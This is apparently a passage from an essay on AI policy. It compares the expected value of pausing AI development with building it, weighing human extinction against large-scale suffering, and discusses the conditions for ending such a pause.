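The case for a pause doesn't depend on torment if the pause delays the benefits of AI without losing many of them. Scher and colleagues would keep today's safe applications and stop only dangerous advances until development can proceed safely. If the good future after pausing were worth 0.5 instead of 0.1, and we counted extinction but not torment, pausing would have an expected value of 0.44, against 0.35 for building. Pausing would still have the higher expected value as long as that future were worth more than about 0.41.

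In that case, the possible torment could be an argument against pausing. If pausing were ten times as likely as building to cause it, building would become better once the torment was worse than 100,000 extinctions. So someone who supports a pause to reduce the risk of extinction also has to ask whether pausing makes torment more likely, unless they think nothing could be that bad.

Whether to pause may depend on the conditions for ending the pause. If governments allow development to restart as soon as scientists can control AI, a company could still run billions of obedient programs that suffer. Someone who wants a pause to prevent torment would need more conditions, such as a credible way to tell whether a system can suffer, legal limits on copying systems that might, and safeguards against small errors that reverse an AI's goals.
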